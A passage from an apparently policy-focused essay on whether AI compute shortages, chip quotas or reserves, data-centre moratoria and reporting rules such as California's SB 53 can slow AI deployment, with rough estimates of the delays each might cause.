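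A quota would probably raise prices, as the shortage did, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips. High prices in an ordinary shortage encourage manufacturers to expand, but a quota would discourage them, so output might take years to recover after regulators lifted the quota.

A reserve would avoid that problem at great expense. JPMorgan expects shipments of 23.3 million AI chips in 2027. Half the chips shipped in six months would be about 5.8 million, which would cost roughly $117 billion at an assumed $20,000 each. The chips would lose value in storage, though the reserve could recover some of the money by leasing them for low-risk work. Releasing them all at once would cause the kind of jump in AI use that the reserve was meant to prevent.

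Neither version would hold back AI by as much as the number of chips suggests. Suppose a quota cut the growth of computing power from 3.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, while efficiency still improved threefold. Effective capacity would grow 4.5-fold a year. A deployment that needed ten times the available capacity would wait:

ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

Without the quota it would wait about one year. Regulators would have to keep tightening the quota as methods improved, and they would need good information about those methods.

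The third advantage is that a law can cover internal use. In a shortage, a developer can keep its best model for its own staff. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. But Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly summary might have arrived after the announcement. The law also sets no limit on internal use.

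Some developers themselves want a deliberate limit. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. She notes that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025. Unlike a shortage, an agreement of this kind could set conditions for speeding up again, such as passing a test.

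### Data-centre moratoria

A moratorium on new data centres deliberately limits compute, but usually for reasons other than the dangers of AI. Residents tend to worry about electricity bills, water, noise, land and air pollution. In 2026 the governors of Texas and New York were among those calling for a pause on new data-centre campuses, and construction bans were already holding up some American projects. Local opposition can also stop a project without a general ban, as it did with Digital Gateway in Virginia.

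How much a moratorium slows AI depends on how easily developers can build elsewhere:

capacity lost = capacity blocked × (1 − share that moves elsewhere in time)

Suppose moratoria blocked the sites for a fifth of the world's new capacity in a year, and developers found other sites for three quarters of it. The world would lose 5 per cent of that year's additions. If total capacity would otherwise have grown 3.4-fold, it would grow 3.28-fold instead, a delay of about 11 days. If developers found no other sites, the delay would be about six weeks.

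A moratorium on new data centres would have a larger effect if many places acted together, or if they blocked sites that already had a grid connection, because replacing such sites can take years. But it would block a data centre for hospital records as well as one for training the next leading model. It would also leave existing data centres running, including those where developers use their unreleased models. A moratorium may be a sensible way to protect a town's air or electricity supply, and people should judge it mainly on those grounds.

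### The danger of counting on scarcity

Governments may have too little time to prepare if they postpone rules because they expect a shortage to slow the spread of a new kind of AI for years. Suppose replacing office workers on a large scale would take ten times the available capacity. At the growth rate of early 2026, a regulator would have 23 months to prepare, or 12 if models also became three times as efficient each year. If developers also cut research from 60 to 40 per cent of their computing power, the capacity for customers would immediately rise by half, leaving the regulator about 10 months.

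Such changes can come with little warning, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and the fall in rents in November did. The shortage could also last longer than expected. If regulators prepare for a fast rollout and it turns out to be slow, they will only have finished early, although a rule written too soon may fit the technology badly.

Laws can take longer to pass and take effect than the shortage lasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in 2026, but the law won't take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). California passed SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction, but the state's first annual review of whether the law's computing-power threshold still fits the technology isn't due until January 2027.

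Governments could get some warning by requiring large developers to report how much computing power they have, how much more they expect within a year, and how they divide it between research and serving customers. Cloud companies already record much of this for billing. A regulator could use these figures to set deadlines based on the capacity developers are about to receive, and bring the deadlines forward when a company signs a large lease or moves chips from research to serving customers.
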